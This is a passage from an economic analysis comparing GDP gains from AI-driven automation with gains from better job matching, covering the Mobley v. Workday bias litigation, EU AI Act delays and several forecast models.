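The disagreement about Black men may come from differences in the models or in the tests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the design of an audit can affect the result about as much as the applicant's group does. Most of these audits also test a general-purpose model with a simple prompt, not the products employers buy.

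### The Workday case and European rules

The main American lawsuit over such products is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its system. He argues that its screening has a disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In July 2024 the court let that claim proceed but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action alleging age discrimination.

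Private lawsuits matter more because the federal government has withdrawn from this area. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

Workday has lost most of the legal arguments since. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law proceed. She reasoned that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to the law firm podcast Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. But the plaintiffs have little evidence of how the software treats different groups. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a ruling that Workday may withhold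 its bias tests under attorney-client privilege.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people. The company also says that plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

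The European Union's AI Act classes systems that filter or rank job applicants as high-risk, so their suppliers will have to control the quality of training data and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had been published by the time of the update. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive and says that the delay only provides more time.

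### More output without more wellbeing

GDP measures what people produce, not whether they like the work. Suppose a teacher earning $59,100 would need 30 per cent more pay, or about $76,800, to find legal work as attractive as teaching. If she becomes a lawyer at $70,700, GDP rises by $11,600, but she is as badly off as if she had stayed in teaching and taken a pay cut of about $4,700.

She would not choose this move if she knew what the work was like. She might make it after losing her teaching job, or because a benefits office required her to accept the offer, or because a career tool ranked jobs by pay. The Swedish recommendation system learned from the ads that people clicked on, so its suggestions partly reflected their tastes. A tool that maximised predicted earnings would ignore those tastes and never suggest lower-paid work that someone would enjoy more, even though such a move leaves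 the worker better off while reducing GDP.

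## How do the two sources of growth compare on one scale, and how do they affect each other?

GDP is the most practical scale for comparing growth from automation with growth from reallocation because forecasters of both use it. However, it leaves out part of what people gain from better-suited work.

### Forecasts for matching technology

In 2015 the McKinsey Global Institute, in *Connecting talent with opportunity in the digital age*, estimated that online talent platforms could add $2.7 trillion, or 2.0 per cent, to world GDP by 2025. The platforms ranged from job sites such as LinkedIn to gig-work apps such as Uber. The institute described five channels:

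- Up to 230 million people would find new jobs faster.
- Up to 200 million who were inactive or working part time would get more hours through freelance platforms.
- Up to 60 million would find work that suited their skills or preferences better.
- Up to 50 million would move from informal to formal jobs.
- Young people would choose better courses because they could see which skills employers wanted. This would recover some of the $89 billion that seven large countries misspend on higher education.

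Most of the forecast gain probably came from more work rather than better-suited work. The forecast included 72 million extra full-time jobs, about 2 per cent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If the people in those jobs produced as much as the average worker, they would account for the whole 2.0 per cent gain. If each of the 60 million better-matched people produced a tenth more, world GDP would rise by less than 0.2 per cent.

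World GDP figures can't show whether the forecast came true, because a gain of 0.2 percentage points a year is too small to detect. The United States is a better test, since McKinsey expected its relatively fluid job market to bring significant gains. According to Oxera's *AI at work* (2023), a consultancy report that LinkedIn commissioned, LinkedIn's American users in December 2019 equalled 84 per cent of the country's working-age population. Yet by 2025 unemployment lasted 5 per cent longer than before the pandemic, and the job-finding rate was 12 per cent lower. This doesn't refute the forecast, since hiring might have slowed even more without the platforms. But it is hard to reconcile with faster job searches, the channel that was supposed to help the most people.

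Oxera estimated the value of AI in recruitment at $168 billion for the United States in 2019, €104 billion for the European Union and £22 billion for the United Kingdom. The American figure is about 0.8 per cent of GDP. Of this, $115 billion is meant to come from easier search, and Oxera calculated it with Martellini and Menzio's method:

annual gain = (growth in applications per vacancy − 0.32 × growth in the labour force) ÷ 3.6

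Applications per vacancy grew by 2.2 per cent a year and the labour force by 0.85 per cent. After removing the part of the growth in applications that comes from having more workers, and with α equal to 3.6 in the paper's formula, the gain is 0.54 per cent of GDP a year.

The growth in applications took place between 1982 and 2011, when job-seekers were moving from newspaper advertisements to online job boards, but Oxera attributes the whole improvement to AI. Its background figures also make the result implausible. It credits AI in recruitment with raising British productivity by 0.56 per cent a year, but reports that British productivity grew by only 0.5 per cent a year between 2008 and 2020, so everything else combined would have had to lower productivity slightly.

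The remaining $53 billion is the estimated cost to workers of not knowing what job offers to expect. Oxera took a published estimate of $817 a year for each worker with a degree and $175 for each worker without one, added these up across the workforce, and kept 84 per cent of the total to match LinkedIn's share of the population. This assumes that AI removes the entire cost for everyone with a LinkedIn account. It also adds a welfare loss to a GDP gain, which are different things.

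A third figure, that 20 per cent better matching would raise output by 2.7 per cent, is attributed to a Brookings commentary, but Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching* contains neither number. It links mismatched hiring to lower productivity and output without estimating the loss. The claim may be a garbled version of McKinsey's forecast, which pairs $2.7 trillion with 2.0 per cent, though this is a guess. A gain of that size is possible. In Martellini and Menzio's formula, 20 per cent more meetings between workers and employers make the average match 1.8 per cent more productive if α is 10 and 3.7 per cent more productive if α is 5. But "better matching" could mean something other than more meetings, so the claim can't support a forecast.

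### The main estimates in one table

The table converts the main estimates to the same units. Some studies estimate a possible gain without a date. For these, an asterisk marks the annual figure that would follow if the whole gain arrived over ten years. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), an automation forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, uses Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

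| Estimate | What it counts | Horizon | Per cent of GDP | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automation** | | | | |
| Acemoglu | TFP from cheaper tasks | 10 years | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Productivity from cheaper tasks | to 2035 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | TFP, with links between industries | 10 years | 2.5 to 6.2 | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP from cheaper tasks | 10 years | 6.8 | 0.68 |
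| Goldman Sachs | World GDP | 10 years after wide adoption | 7 | 0.7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | GDP | 6 years | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | GDP | 6 years | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | GDP | 6 years | 32 | 4.7 |
| **Reallocation** | | | | |
| Hsieh and colleagues, past gain | Earnings per person, from falling barriers | 50 years | about 40 | 0.7 |
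| Hsieh and colleagues, remaining gain | No barriers for women and Black men | none | 9.9 | 0.95* |
| Bagger and Lentz, free search | Perfect sorting in Denmark | none | 8.1 | 0.78* |
| Bagger and Lentz, present search costs | Best search effort in Denmark | none | 1.4 | 0.14* |
| OECD, education and field mismatch | Average country matches the best | none | about 6 | 0.6* |
| McKinsey Global Institute | World GDP, from online platforms | 10 years | 2.0 | 0.2 |
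| Oxera | Easier search and better information | yearly | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Swedish job recommendations, used by a fifth of workers | Extra employment | none | 0.14 | 0.01* |

The automation rows are forecasts of what firms will do with AI. Most of the reallocation rows are upper limits on what any change could achieve, with or without AI. The comparable limit for automation would be 14.4 per cent, which Acemoglu's formula gives if AI does every task. The past gain is the only large reallocation figure for growth that has already happened. It added about as much each year as Aghion and Bunel expect from AI, but over fifty years instead of ten, and it came from changes in law, schooling and social norms.

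### Three illustrative scenarios

To compare like with like, a forecaster needs to know how much of the possible reallocation gain AI could deliver:

gain after ten years = output lost to misallocation × share of the loss AI could remove × adoption

Nobody has measured the second or third of these inputs, so every assumption in the next table is illustrative.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
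| Output lost to misallocation (assumed) | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| Share of the loss AI could remove (assumed) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Adoption within ten years (assumed) | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Gain after ten years | 0.06% | 0.75% | 7.2% |
| Points a year | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| American workers who would have to move, if each then produced 10% more | 1 million | 12 million | 113 million |

The 2 per cent is the bottom of the range from the Swedish study of job allocation, and the 6 per cent is the OECD-based figure. The 18 per cent is the sum of the 9.9 per cent for remaining barriers and the 8.1 per cent for perfect sorting, and it is too high because the two overlap.

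The shares in the second row are easier to reach than they look, because the output lost grows with the square of the wedges. Shrinking every wedge by 13 per cent would remove a quarter of the loss, and shrinking each by 29 per cent would remove half. But AI has little influence over many wedges, such as licensing rules, housing costs and what girls learn about careers in childhood. The calculation also assumes that each user gains as much when everyone has the tool as when few people do. The evidence on job applications that take little effort to produce gives reason to doubt this.

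The last row is a check on whether the results are believable. About 157 million Americans have jobs. If each job change made a worker 10 per cent more productive, 113 million workers would have to change jobs to raise output by 7.2 per cent. If each change added 20 per cent, 57 million would still have to move. People change jobs often, but most moves don't bring gains this large, so the high scenario is very unlikely within ten years.

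The middle reallocation scenario is about as large as Acemoglu's forecast for automation, so if he is right, the two sources of growth could be similar in size. If AI proves much more capable than he expects, automation would add more. Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, at 8.3 per cent in six years, is eleven times the middle reallocation scenario, and their extreme scenario is more than four times the high reallocation scenario.

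These pairings matter because the gains from better matching and from automation probably rise together. An AI system that could reliably judge who would make a good accountant would have to know a lot about accounting, and could probably do much of the work. One exception is the Swedish recommendation system, which used only click records and could not have done any of the jobs it recommended. AI could therefore match people to jobs well while automating little, but this becomes less likely as the systems improve.

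Both gains could also take longer than ten years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) described a "productivity J-curve", in which firms adopting a broadly useful technology first spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation, so measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises. Moving people into new roles is part of that early spending. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) points out that flat productivity figures today are compatible with either a small effect or a large one that has yet to arrive.

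### Automation depends on where displaced workers go

Compounding between the two gains hardly matters. If automation adds 6.8 per cent to output and reallocation adds 0.75 per cent, together they add 7.6 per cent, only 0.05 percentage points more than their sum. The two affect each other more through what happens to displaced workers and how much production still depends on people.

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce American labour demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs over the next decade, while growth elsewhere creates more than 40 million. Much of the shift would happen within occupations, but 11 million people, about 7 per cent of employees, might need a new one. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in offices, shops and transport. About 60 per cent of the growing employment is in the best-paid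 two-fifths, and much of the increase is in health care, construction and management.

As a rough calculation, suppose the 11 million earn 70 per cent of the average wage and labour receives 60 per cent of output. Their work is then worth about 2.9 per cent of GDP (0.07 × 0.7 × 0.6). If software does the same work for 27 per cent less, as in the example of the insurance clerks, the saving is 0.8 per cent of GDP. The country gains that amount if every displaced worker finds a job worth as much as the old one. The table shows other cases.

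| Where the displaced workers end up | Gain in GDP |
|---|---|
| All in jobs worth as much as before | 0.8% |
| Half in jobs worth 30% less | 0.35% |
| Half in jobs worth 15% less | 0.6% |
| All in jobs worth 20% more | 1.4% |

The same automation could produce a gain four times as large in the best case as in the worst. A matching or training tool that halved the losses of the worst-placed workers, from 30 to 15 per cent, would be worth about 0.2 per cent of GDP. That is more than the gain from reallocation in the low scenario, but it would count as part of the automation gain. Forecasts based on Hulten's theorem already assume the first row.

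The worse rows are plausible. Ramírez and colleagues think that almost half of the workers who have to move may face large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credential requirements. They distinguish legally required credentials from those that employers merely prefer. AI could help with employer preferences by improving skill tests, since a company can quickly drop a degree requirement that it no longer needs. A nurse would still need years of study to get a licence unless the law changed.

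Automation can also create new misallocation. Ramírez and colleagues expect new tasks to take up more than 15 per cent of working time for over 70 per cent of workers, including many who keep the same job. Someone well suited to a job that is mostly drafting may be badly suited to it once it is mostly dealing with clients. Suppose that each year this leaves another 1 per cent of workers in jobs where they produce 10 per cent less than they could elsewhere, and that nobody moves. After ten years, a tenth of workers would be badly placed, and output would be about 1 per cent below its potential. Good matching would then bring gains every year, not just once. But a matching model trained on past careers would be a poor guide, because the jobs would have changed.

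### How the value of moving people changes as machines do more

If the number of machines stays fixed, moving workers into better-suited jobs raises output by roughly the percentage rise in their productivity times the labour share, which is the share of output paid to workers. An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts wages at about 60 per cent of output. At that share, a 5 per cent rise in productivity from better placement raises output by about 3 per cent. If the labour share fell to 30 per cent, the same improvement would add 1.5 per cent, and if it fell to 5 per cent, only 0.25 per cent. Over time, firms would buy more machines for the more productive workers to use, which would add to the gain.

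Whether AI lowers the labour share depends on whether it takes over new tasks or gets better at the tasks it already does. The model of weak links from the automation forecasts can show both, with the same elasticity of substitution of one half. Output is

Y = 1 ÷ (β² ÷ K + (1−β)² ÷ L)

where β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is how much machines can do, and L is how much people can do. L starts at 1, and better placement raises it to 1.05.

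| | Tasks done by machines | K | Output | Labour share | Gain from placing workers better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Machines become ten times better at the same tasks | 50% | 10 | 3.6 | 91% | 4.5% |
| Machines also take over most of the other tasks | 90% | 10 | 11.0 | 11% | 0.5% |

In the second row, machines' work is plentiful and cheap, so people's work limits output and becomes more valuable. The same improvement in matching people to work now raises output by nearly twice the percentage it did at the start. In the third row, output is three times as high again, but people do so little of the work that placing them better hardly matters.

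Radiology looks more like the second row so far. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. According to ProMarket, American hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training posts in 2025, 5.2 per cent more than the year before. When hospitals still need radiologists, it matters more whether the best-suited people go into the job. However, the number of posts reflects what hospitals expect to need, and they could be wrong. The same article argues that even where AI raises both output and employment, most of the gain goes to the owners of capital, so a growing occupation need not have a growing labour share.

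Restrepo's model describes where the third row leads if computers eventually do all of the work that growth depends on. The labour share then can't exceed

people's computing equivalent ÷ (computers' capacity + people's computing equivalent)

As the economy grows, moving someone to a better-suited job still adds the same amount of output, but that amount is a smaller share of the total. If better matching adds $1 trillion to a $30 trillion economy, it raises output by 3.3 per cent. In an economy ten times as large, the same $1 trillion raises output by 0.33 per cent.

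Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of when that might happen. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. Computers would take 44 to 62 years to catch up if their capacity grew by 29 per cent a year, as it did between 1980 and 2007, and 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. Even then, people could receive up to half of all income, and reallocation would still be valuable.

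These dates could be far too late. A brain uses most of its capacity for things no employer pays for, such as seeing and walking, and software may need only a tiny fraction of it to do an office job. If replacing a worker took a thousandth of the computing power that Restrepo's brain figures imply, and capacity doubled every year, computers would catch up about ten years sooner, in 6 to 13 years. The reallocation scenarios cover ten years, so this could happen before or after they end.
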